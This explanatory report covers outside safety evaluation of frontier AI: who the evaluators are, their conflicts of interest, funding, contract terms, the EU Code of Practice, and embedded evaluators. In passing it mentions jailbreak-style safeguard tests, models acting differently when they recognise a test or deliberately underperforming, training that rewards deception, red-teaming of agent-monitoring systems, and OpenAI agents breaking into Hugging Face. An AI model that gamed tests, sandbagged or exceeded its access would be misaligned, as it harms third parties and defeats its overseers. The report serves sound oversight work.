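# Choosing outside evaluators for AI safety: who tests and audits AI developers, and how conflicts of interest are handled

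## Outside safety evaluation and what counts as a conflict of interest

In outside safety evaluation, people from outside an AI company test its systems and examine the company itself. It mainly concerns companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. Outside evaluators check whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, whether its safeguards work, and whether the developer follows the safety practices it has announced. Some of their results appear in a system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model.

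Developers test their own models, but an outside evaluator can bring expertise the company lacks and usually has less to lose from an unwelcome result, though how much less depends on the arrangement. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside evaluations typically happen because a developer either opts in to them or commissions and pays for them. In both cases the developer largely controls what the evaluator examines, who does the work and what the public can read. An evaluator that depends on the developer for income, access or future work has a conflict of interest, and anyone who relies on its findings has to decide how far to discount them.

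### What outside evaluators do

A capability test measures how well a model performs tasks that could matter to someone planning harm. For example, the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes how SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk, tested an OpenAI model before its release. The model scored higher than any SecureBio had previously tested on three of four knowledge benchmarks (fixed sets of questions used to compare models). A variant without the usual safeguards also found a way past certain systems that screen orders for synthetic DNA, though a malicious actor would find the method inconvenient in practice. Results like these can show outsiders that a model has an ability, and has more of it than earlier models, but not how many people could do harm with its help. Human uplift studies come closer to measuring that by comparing people who use the model with people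 who have only ordinary resources such as an internet search.

A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. Evaluators have to adjust prompts and tools to draw out a model's best performance, a process called elicitation. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of government institutes called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that evaluators can miss a model's abilities without effective elicitation. It also distinguishes capability tests from propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. For example, a model may be able to deceive its users but very seldom do so. Propensity can be hard to measure because a model that can recognise a test may behave differently in one. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control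 over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that little can be concluded with certainty from the results beyond the settings of the test. He also thought there was fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks to pursue a long-term goal.

Red-teaming is an attempt to make a system misbehave in order to find its flaws. When testers target a model's protections, this is called a safeguard test. They write prompts to get round the model's refusals, or lead it through a long conversation towards an answer it would have refused at the start. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but failure to find one is much weaker evidence that the model is safe, because the result depends on the testers' skill and patience. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, acknowledges in its report on third-party assessments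 that even expert teams can miss a new kind of attack, and that the most dangerous ones may be discovered only after release.

Other outsiders examine the developer's own risk assessment. They can repeat selected tests, which is most useful where a result falls just short of a danger threshold in the developer's safety policy. They can also check whether a test measures the right thing. A hacking exercise, for example, may measure skill at puzzles rather than the ability to attack a real network. The Frontier Model Forum describes a broader review, in which experts follow the argument from the test results to the claim that the model is safe enough to release, and look for places where the developer has treated a failure to find danger as proof that there is none. Such reviews can establish that a conclusion follows from the reported evidence, but reviewers cannot tell that a test was run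 badly unless they repeat it.

An audit checks a company's claims or practices against stated criteria and ends in a conclusion on which others can rely. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that audits should cover the whole company, including its information security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, based on how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They place the best current practice at the first level and consider the top two not yet feasible. If they are right, anyone reading a favourable assessment today still relies a good deal on the developer's candour. Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that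 could carry out such audits, so they have an interest in the market they propose, though this does not make their account of current practice less plausible.

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access to staff, systems or training runs. Most outside tests reach a model through an API, the same kind of remote connection that customers' software uses. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue that testers with only this access cannot judge risks that arise from how the company runs its models internally. In March 2026 a staff member of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) spent three weeks red-teaming a subset of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR identified several previously unknown vulnerabilities, which no remote test of a finished model would have found, but it could not have vouched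 for the monitoring systems outside that subset. A second embedded assessment, at OpenAI, followed in July and August.

None of this work certifies that a system is safe. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considers the science too young for that and describes an independent evaluation as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities. The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* treats such admissions as a reason to reject the whole arrangement. It argues that if evaluators cannot establish that a system is safe, a regime that lets developers continue until a third party demonstrates danger puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. This is an objection to the rule for acting on results, so more honest evaluators would not resolve it. A clean report means that particular testers, with particular access, found no danger, so its worth depends on how hard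 they looked, which readers can rarely see. An evaluator who wants to please a developer can do so by searching slightly less hard, without falsifying anything.

### Who the evaluators are

Research nonprofits do much of the best-known outside safety evaluation. NPR described METR, SecureBio, Redwood Research and Transluce as nonprofits in September 2026. A nonprofit does not pay out profits to owners, but it may still charge developers or need their cooperation.

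Specialist companies sell evaluations. Irregular, a security company, tests what models can do in cyberattacks. Humane Intelligence is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. The paper by Kalkar and colleagues has four authors, two of whom work there. The large consulting firms have also entered the field, including Accenture, which agreed in September 2026 to place evaluators inside Anthropic.

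Developers also engage individual experts, such as biosecurity specialists or professional hackers. These experts often help design a test without judging the developer's safety claims. The Frontier Model Forum calls such help "supplementation" and treats it as separate from checking claims. A developer's mention of outside expertise therefore does not by itself mean that the experts endorsed its conclusions. For example, a biologist may have written test questions without assessing how the company interpreted the answers.

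Government institutes make up the remaining group. UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department of Commerce. Brundage and colleagues credit the institutes' pre-release testing with finding safety problems that developers then addressed. Public funding means the institutes don't need fees from developers, but it can expose them to political pressure. Brundage and colleagues call for auditors to be free of both political and commercial influence.

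Writers disagree about which of these providers count as "third parties". *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on the reporting of flaws in AI systems, calls evaluators under contract to the developer second parties and reserves "third party" for independent researchers without conflicts of interest. The Frontier Model Forum uses the term for assessors whom developers engage, and accepts that a sufficiently independent team inside the company could do some of the same open-ended testing. A claim of "third-party testing" can therefore mean quite different things. An "outside evaluator" is simply a person or organisation that is not part of the developer, and who may or may not be independent of it.

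### Where conflicts of interest come from

A conflict of interest is a tie or incentive that could bias an evaluator's judgement, whether or not it does. An evaluator with a conflict may still be completely honest, and a report can be careless or wrong even when there is no conflict.

The most familiar source of conflicts of interest is the fee, and the conflict is worst when the amount depends on the result. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of evaluators, has proposed minimum conditions for independent evaluation. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), these cover pay that depends on results, access to models, and recusal, meaning that a person with a conflict stands aside. SecureBio follows principles that build on this standard. A fixed fee removes the reward for any particular finding, but the evaluator may still hope for another contract. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues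 argue in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that an organisation that needs continuous demand from the companies it evaluates has a reason to keep them content with favourable assessments. There are few frontier developers, so losing one client can be serious. If losing a developer's business would threaten the evaluator's survival, the evaluator is financially dependent on that developer.

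An evaluator can also have financial interests apart from any payment for the evaluation. It may sell consulting to the developer or resell the developer's products, and a harsh report could put those sales at risk. It may also own shares. Epoch AI, a research organisation that produces benchmarks and data on AI, discloses that it does paid work for partners, at or above industry consultants' rates, and that it holds semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. These holdings give Epoch AI a stake in the industry's fortunes, but their link to any one evaluation is weak. The link would be much stronger for an evaluator with a large block of shares in the company whose model it was testing.

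NPR notes that the ties between evaluators and the companies they assess can be personal. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to go easy on it, and one who has just left a developer may be judging the work of friends. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods, which would require people to wait a set time before moving from an auditor to the industry or from the industry to an auditor.

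An evaluator that refuses all fees can still depend on the developer for access. METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, apart from free use of the companies' products, and it keeps control of its research methods. Even so, NPR reports that METR has disclosed that this free use and its work with unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". The incentive remains because the companies choose whether to grant access. Kalkar and colleagues describe outside evaluation as a whole as relying on the goodwill of a small group of companies, and an evaluator that embarrasses one of them may find it less willing to help with the next report. Losing that help could harm an organisation that exists to study frontier models more than losing a fee would.

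### Independence in fact and in appearance

Financial auditors distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. An evaluator is independent in fact if they are actually free from influence when reaching a judgement, and independent in appearance if they have no ties that would lead a reasonable, informed observer to doubt that freedom. The distinction carries over fairly well to AI, because observers of an AI evaluation, like readers of company accounts, cannot inspect the evaluator's state of mind and have to go by the ties they can see. UK AISI says outside evaluations often carry weight because the people who run them are independent and have no conflicting interests. In its discussion of independent evaluations, NTIA, a US government agency, quotes a respondent who called it "a clear conflict of interest" to let developers certify their own software.

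The history of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, illustrates the difference between independence in fact and independence in appearance. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the questions. OpenAI can also see the problems and solutions, except for a holdout of 50 questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that the mathematicians who contributed did not know about the funding and the access, which became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's performance. The holdout matters for independence in fact, because Epoch AI could use it to check whether a model did well only on problems that OpenAI had already seen. It did little for independence in appearance, because people who learn of such an arrangement late have reason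 to wonder what else they have not been told.

METR's statement about cordial relations lets readers judge the risk for themselves, which helps its credibility. But this disclosure doesn't reduce METR's need for access.

### How much of the testing outsiders do, and who funds it

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, gives the broadest count so far of outside evaluations and their funding. The researchers traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models to the organisation responsible for it and to that organisation's funders. They then compared the concentration of funding with what random allocation would produce.

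The researchers mapped 519 evaluations, of which 68% were internal to the developers and roughly 166 came from outside, a little over two per system card on average. They describe the visible outside evaluation as thin. The same evaluators recur across developers, and some receive funding from a developer whose models they help evaluate. The rest of the funding comes largely from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and this concentration was significantly greater than chance would explain.

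Repeated work with the same few companies matters as much as direct funding in creating conflicts of interest, because evaluators have an interest in keeping future work and access even when nobody pays them. Funding is also concentrated, so an organisation that turns down developers' money may rely on one or two foundations instead, and their priorities can shape what it chooses to test.

The researchers caution that their map contains only what evaluators and funders disclose. It would understate the amount of outside testing if developers commission tests and leave them out of the system card, and it would understate ties to developers if evaluators leave out some of their funders. The 68% is a share of the number of evaluations, so it doesn't reflect how much time or access went into each.

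## How AI companies find and contract outside evaluators

Outside testing before a model's release was still rare in 2024. In the first half of 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, but developers do not appear to have given it privileged access to any model in the months that followed. Google DeepMind gave UK AISI limited access to a model and let a few other groups test Gemini 1.5 Pro. Few other cases were publicly known.

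The practice has grown since then. Published system cards include roughly 166 outside evaluations, and the European Union now has rules on when developers need outside evaluators. In most cases, though, the developer still picks the evaluator and sets the terms. The fullest published account of those terms is OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which includes excerpts from the company's contracts.

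### Deciding what outsiders should test

The developer first decides which questions to send to outside evaluators and in what form. OpenAI uses three forms. In an independent evaluation, an outside team uses its own methods to test what the model can do. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged tests of whether the model could work alone on long tasks, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems. In a methodology review, outsiders examine tests OpenAI has run itself. In expert probing, specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and report their findings in a structured survey.

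OpenAI chose a methodology review for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. The company wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain the model to be dangerous in biology or hacking. It did the retraining itself, then spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with outside reviewers. OpenAI changed its final procedure in response to their recommendations, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

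OpenAI said it did not ask the reviewers to run the experiment themselves because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure or expertise. That is plausible for an experiment of this size, but the developer itself decides when a test is too demanding for outsiders.

### Finding and vetting organisations

OpenAI names several of the organisations it has worked with, including METR, SecureBio, Irregular and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. It says they have deep expertise. OpenAI does not explain in its post how it chooses between candidates or whether an organisation can apply.

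Google DeepMind gave a similar account in its 2024 technical report on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It chose outside groups from universities, civil society and business for their expertise in areas such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. An outsider could not tell from either account why one group was chosen over another.

Inviting known organisations is quick, which matters when a release date is close. It also saves the developer some work, because outside testing takes up the developer's staff time. Anthropic once said that its collaboration with METR had needed significant scientific and engineering support from Anthropic. A developer that has already worked with an evaluator has a practical reason to return to it, apart from any hope of a friendly report. An open call would reach groups the developer does not know, but it takes weeks and the developer then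 has to vet the applicants.

Developers vet evaluators for security as well as skill, because an evaluator may handle an unreleased model, or a version that will answer dangerous questions, and a leak could do real harm. OpenAI sets strict security requirements for this kind of access. Larger organisations can meet such requirements more easily than a university group or a two-person nonprofit, so the rules can exclude some smaller evaluators even when the developer doesn't intend to.

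### Recruiting individual experts and red-teamers

Developers also recruit individual experts. In 2023 OpenAI set up its Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of outside experts from many fields who help it assess risks. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) states that the company worked with more than 100 external red-teamers before it launched GPT-4o. Between them they spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries. They had access to successive versions of the model over several months.

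A large and varied group of red-teamers can find problems that a small team would miss, such as a safeguard that works in English and fails in another language. But each person tests only part of the model's behavior, so even if they all report honestly on what they tried, none of them may be able to judge whether the model is safe to release.

Expert panels are smaller and have a narrower task. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, OpenAI invited specialists to try biological scenarios of their own. The specialists used a "helpful-only" model, which answers even harmful requests, and scored how much it would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. The scores for novices are expert opinion, since no novices took part. A human uplift study would have measured the effect directly but cost more.

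A bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find and report flaws, is open to far more people. OpenAI ran one through the platform Bugcrowd in 2025 and said that it permitted and encouraged good-faith security researchers to do responsible red-teaming through the programme. Because participants are paid for finding flaws, their incentive is the opposite of that of an evaluator whose client hopes for a clean report. The sponsor still decides which kinds of flaw qualify.

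By November 2025 OpenAI also had standing advisory groups, including a Global Physician Network and an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. Their members guide its work on mental health and users' well-being rather than test for dangerous capabilities.

### Confidentiality, access and time

Evaluators who work with unreleased models sign a non-disclosure agreement. In one of the excerpts that OpenAI published, confidential information includes the terms of the agreement, the evaluator's own work product, and what the evaluator learns about OpenAI's business and technology. The evaluator may use this information only to perform services for OpenAI.

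Another excerpt, which calls the outside party a researcher, is looser. Its confidentiality duties lapse after two years, except for trade secrets, and the researcher may make disclosures required by law or a court. None of the excerpts has an exception for an evaluator who wants to warn a regulator about an alarming finding on their own initiative. The full contracts may contain one, since OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative.

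By default, OpenAI gives assessors models that it intends to release. It provides more when it agrees that the evaluation needs it:

- early checkpoints, which are versions saved before development has finished
- helpful-only models and others with fewer safeguards, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do
- the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces on the way to an answer, which can reveal that it is deliberately underperforming on a test
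- zero data retention, meaning that OpenAI keeps no record of the evaluator's questions or the model's answers.

The last of these protects the evaluator and also keeps the test valid. A developer that kept the questions could train later models on them, even by accident, and the test would then measure what the models had memorized.

OpenAI's post sets no standard length for an evaluation. Google DeepMind gave its outside groups access to Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks" through a chat interface and an API. The groups could turn the safety filters down or off. Some worked full time and others worked one to three days a week, so groups named in the same report may have done very different amounts of work.

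### Payment

OpenAI offers compensation to all its third-party assessors, though some decline it. The compensation can be money, credits that cover the cost of using the model, or both. OpenAI says no payment depends on the results. Google DeepMind also compensated the groups that tested Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Credits are a smaller conflict of interest than cash, because an evaluator can't pay salaries with them. But testing an advanced model thoroughly can require a great many runs, so an evaluator that accepts credits, even if it refuses fees, still depends on the developer for the means to do the work and has to stop testing if the credits run out.

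OpenAI's post gives no figures for what it pays evaluators. The stricter of the two confidentiality excerpts makes the terms of the agreement confidential, so an evaluator bound by it could not reveal the fee without permission either. Outsiders who know that an evaluator was paid therefore cannot tell whether the fee was a small part of its income or most of it, which makes its financial dependence hard to judge.

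### Approval before publication

In the last step, the developer reviews the evaluator's draft. OpenAI says it reviews and approves assessors' publications to protect confidential information and ensure factual accuracy. After such reviews, METR and Irregular published reports on GPT-5, and Apollo Research published one on o1, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI also summarizes assessors' work in its system cards.

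The contract language is broader than that explanation. Evaluators may use their work for research, publication and teaching if the use is not commercial, discloses no confidential information and has OpenAI's written approval. The excerpt does not limit OpenAI's reasons for refusing approval or set a deadline for its answer. In practice, OpenAI may well object only to secrets and errors, but nothing in the excerpt would let an evaluator hold it to that.

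The definition of a "non-public model" covers any version or snapshot that OpenAI has not released by the date on which the evaluator wants to publish, and everything the evaluator produced with such a version is confidential. OpenAI may never release an early checkpoint or a helpful-only model, so results from these versions can stay confidential even after the finished product is on sale, although they are often the best evidence of what the model could do if misused.

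### When the EU Code of Practice requires outside evaluators

In the European Union, outside evaluation is now one way developers show that they comply with the AI Act. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out what this involves. Its safety rules apply to the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk". The chairs who led the drafting assumed the rules would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the same text.

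Signing the Code is voluntary. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the 29 signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on evaluators. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. *AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm UGGC Avocats, explains that companies that don't sign can prove compliance by other means, and that the Commission has said it will subject them to stricter controls.

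A signatory must carry out a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. The assessment must cover at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. For each risk, the signatory must run its own tests and, unless one of two exemptions applies, ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations".

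The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question, the new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, and there must be no known difference that would materially raise the risk. A new flagship model will usually fail on scores alone, but a minor update could pass. The reference model may be one that the developer released before the Code existed, even if it never had an outside evaluation, provided that the developer knows it well and nobody has reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

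The second exemption applies when a developer looks for evaluators and fails to appoint any. The developer must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly contacted any evaluators it found. It can then go ahead without them, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

interface's *Position Statement*, from a European think tank, had argued for something very similar: outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. Twenty business days is four weeks, but the Code offers the public call only as an example. A developer could argue that a shorter or more private search was enough. interface defended the exemption on the ground that there were still few evaluators, and thought that a firm default would encourage new ones to enter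 the market. That argument weakens as the field grows. The exemption then does less to solve a shortage and more to give a way out to a developer that searches half-heartedly.

### What qualifies an evaluator under the Code

To be adequately qualified, an outside evaluator needs significant expertise in the risk concerned, experience testing models, and suitable information security. If it needs access to commercially confidential information, it must also have agreed to protect that information. For evaluation teams in general, the Code of Practice suggests credentials such as a PhD or equivalent research experience, a published and widely used evaluation method, or three years' work in a relevant field.

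The stricter a developer is about skill and security, the fewer candidates will qualify, and the easier it becomes to use the search exemption by reporting that the search failed. The developer first decides whether the search has failed, although the regulator can question that decision afterwards.

To count as independent under the Code, an evaluator must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence on the Signatory", or on its subsidiaries and associates. It must also be free from the developer's control in reaching its conclusions and recommendations, supported by contractual safeguards and conflict-of-interest policies. The definition does not mention fees. On a natural reading, a developer may pay an evaluator as long as the evaluator does not come to depend on the money, but the Code sets no threshold for dependence. The definition also does not mention control over publication,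 so an evaluator that reached its findings freely but could not publish them might still count as independent.

Partnership on AI asked for more detail on external evaluations in *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*. The European Commission's AI Office has begun to work on this by developing a system for scoring evaluators on qualification and independence, according to its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. In July 2026, the office presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations, who suggested criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The office says its views may change.

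The same workshop is modest evidence that evaluators are available. The office selected 20 organisations through a public call, partly for their demonstrated experience of testing general-purpose models. They may not all have the staff or security to test the next frontier model, but a developer that claimed to have found no evaluator would need to explain why.

### Resources, access after release and enforcement

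Signatories to the Code of Practice must give outside evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. Depending on the test, access can include the model's internal activations, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers may not undermine an evaluation by storing or analysing the evaluator's test runs without express permission. OpenAI, by comparison, offers zero data retention "where needed".

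Once a model is on the market, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. The same exemption for similarly safe models applies. Developers must also publish the criteria they will use to assess applications, as the Future of Life Institute edition sets out. Evaluators can therefore apply without being invited, which the rules on testing before release do not guarantee.

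These evaluators also get firmer publication rights than OpenAI's contract excerpts provide. The developer may not retaliate against them for testing or publishing, as long as they don't, for example, disrupt the service or misuse personal data. It cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because disclosure would materially increase the risk. However, the rule covers work on models that the public can already use. The Code's provisions on outside testing before release, when a critical report could still affect the decision to launch, set no such limit on delaying or blocking publication.

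On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month, and one set of questions covered independent external evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission has not named the recipients. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself.

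## The case for developers choosing and paying their evaluators

In most outside testing today, the developer finds the evaluator and often pays it. Developers are the main defenders of this arrangement, but their public statements mostly argue for outside testing in general, so readers have to piece together the case for letting the developer arrange it. The developer knows where its risks lie, can protect an unreleased model, can start work quickly, and can pay for skills that donors and governments do not fund at scale. Fixed fees, several evaluators working in parallel, and published results are meant to limit bias.

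### Knowledge, secrecy, speed and money

Internal teams "possess deep knowledge of their systems and development processes", according to the Frontier Model Forum. They know which test result came close to a danger threshold and which safeguard is new, and an outsider without their guidance may spend weeks rediscovering such things. Evaluators therefore have a good reason to ask the developer where to look. This is a weaker reason for the developer to pick them, because it could give the same guidance to evaluators chosen by someone else.

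Developers have a more direct reason to want control, which is to protect their secrets. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, developers fear that evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals. A developer that chooses its own evaluator can turn away an organisation that has poor security or is working for a competitor. But a right to reject such organisations would protect the same secrets without letting the developer choose freely among the rest.

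The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as arguing that laws take time while AI advances very quickly, so companies should set standards voluntarily in the meantime. Anthropic itself moved quickly. It promised on 12 September 2026 to let evaluators work inside the company, and by 15 October six METR employees had office space and company hardware there, as CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports. METR's earlier work at Anthropic that spring probably helped.

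Fast access can also be brief. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI then invited three outside researchers to investigate. They had two days on site at first and six in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to analyse that they gave much of the work to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

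The argument for developers paying their evaluators starts with the range of skills that testing requires. In *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024), a submission to a US standards agency, OpenAI points out that no single organisation can easily hire world-class experts in every relevant field. *Anthropic cherche à financer une génération nouvelle et plus complète de benchmarks* reported that Anthropic began paying outside organisations to build new tests in July of that year because, the company said, demand exceeded supply. The Frontier Model Forum still says that few people combine testing skill with deep knowledge of a field such as biology, and it warns that outside assessment cannot reach the necessary depth and scale without clear economic models.

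Developers can spend sums that few donors could match. Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least a billion dollars to work on new safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. METR, according to the same article, is funded by donations from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as UK AISI. Donors can therefore sustain at least one leading evaluator, though it is less clear that they could sustain a dozen. Even if they cannot, it follows only that developers should supply the money, and someone else could still pick the evaluators.

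### What developers want from outside assessors

The Frontier Model Forum's report on third-party assessments describes its members' practices rather than binding them to rules. It gives outside assessment three purposes:

- **Confirmation** checks work that the developer has already done, from individual tests to the final safety conclusion.
- **Robustness** examines a safety claim by a different route. Assessors use methods of their own, or attack the safeguards as a malicious user would.
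- **Supplementation** gives the developer skills or staff that it lacks.

The case for letting the developer choose is strongest for supplementation. The developer will use the work, so it has good reason to hire someone competent rather than lenient. The case is weaker for confirmation because much of its value lies in convincing outsiders, who need to know that the developer did not pick the assessor for an easy verdict. Robustness testing falls somewhere in between. A new attack is useful to the developer even if nobody else hears of it, but a failure to find one reassures outsiders only if they believe the assessor tried hard.

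The Frontier Model Forum asks four things of any assessment. Assessors should use rigorous methods, report their results fully and be open about the limits of their work. They should have expertise in the risk they are examining. They should get the access and information their task requires, but no more. Someone repeating a test, for example, may need a near-identical model and the exact prompts. Before a developer shares confidential information, assessors must show that they can protect it.

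Under the report's requirements, assessors should exercise independent judgement, and for robustness testing their methods should be independent too. The requirements don't limit fees or other business ties. An assessor could meet all four requirements while earning all its income from the company it assesses.

OpenAI published its priorities and principles for outside assessors on 22 September 2026. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with external safety experts, wrote them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wants assessors to question its assumptions, look for risks it has overlooked and judge for themselves how well its safeguards work.

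The document defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test, such as a claim that a safeguard blocks a certain kind of attack under stated conditions. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. It must also state its assumptions and any remaining risk. This gives assessors a definite argument to dispute and makes it harder for a developer to answer criticism by changing what it claimed.

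Constantin and Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* between them describe the four areas that OpenAI wants assessors to examine:

- safety cases for training, evaluation, use inside the company and public release, including whether staff kept to the conditions and whether training rewards deception
- critical safeguards, including whether they survive attempts to get round them
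- dangerous capabilities in chemistry, biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement
- serious incidents in which a model acted against its developer's intentions.

Seven principles govern the work. They include agreeing on the questions and access in advance, using transparent methods, and choosing expert, independent assessors. Access should be proportionate, within legal, security and intellectual-property limits. Assessors should disclose conflicts of interest and control their own findings. The developer gets time to fix problems before publication and may request redactions.

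Giving developers time to fix problems before a report is published makes sense when the report describes a weakness that attackers could use. The delay is harder to justify when an assessor finds that the company broke its own safety policy, because the public might not learn of it until after the model's release. Still, the promise that evaluators will control their findings is better for them than the terms in OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts, which required the company's written approval for publication.

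### The pledges to embed evaluators

Amodei (2026) made a more ambitious proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, ten days before OpenAI published its principles. He argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. As a first step, he wanted each frontier developer to give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded evaluators. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others.

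Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admits in his argument that its staff are "still the ones choosing what to include and omit". *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights this admission. An evaluator with an employee's access could notice omissions that a reader of the report could not. *Anthropic apre i test sui suoi LLM a valutatori esterni* (TecnoAndroid) reports that Amodei also promised that evaluators could publish key findings without editorial control, and that Anthropic could not redact conclusions merely because they were unfavourable.

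OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called giving independent evaluators employee-like access a great idea and said his company would do the same. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. For example, METR's first alignment assessment covers only one training run, though METR sets its own priorities within that run. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI gives assessors some of the internal resources its own researchers use and describes the agreements as a first phase.

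The pledges support only part of the case for developer choice. METR takes no money from Anthropic, so in the most developed example the company chooses its evaluator but does not pay it. Amodei cites as a precedent bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. But regulators place those supervisors, and a bank cannot replace a strict one with a more lenient one. Anthropic accepts that the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

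Amodei's September essay also called on governments to require other frontier companies to match Anthropic's commitment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, lists embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. He presents voluntary arrangements as a way to start before the law requires them.

### Whether reputation can offset dependence

The main objection is that an evaluator whom the client can drop has a reason to be lenient, even if its fee is fixed or it works for free. Experiments on auditor pay in other industries give some idea of how strong this incentive can be. Without threatening anyone, the developer can invite back the evaluators it found easiest to work with, and after a few years they may make up most of the field.

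Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, also objects to OpenAI's control over the assessors' work. It argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what assessors examine, or let it set different terms for each assessor.

Defenders can reply that evaluators depend on their credibility. If an evaluator overlooks an obvious danger and people find out, its next favourable report will be of little use to any developer. If there are several evaluators, one that is lenient with a model risks being contradicted by another. Developers also have reason to want strict testers, since learning of a weakness from an evaluator does less harm than learning of it from an attack on a customer.

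METR's experience gives this reply some support. Its staff helped investigate the Hugging Face attack and published what they found, and OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR less than three months later. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR also questioned the methodology of an Anthropic risk report, though it agreed that the risk was low. But METR is well known and doesn't need developers' fees, and people would have noticed if OpenAI had dropped it after such a public incident. A small company that depends on developers' contracts has much less protection. Neither case shows what happens when an evaluator tells a developer not to release a model.

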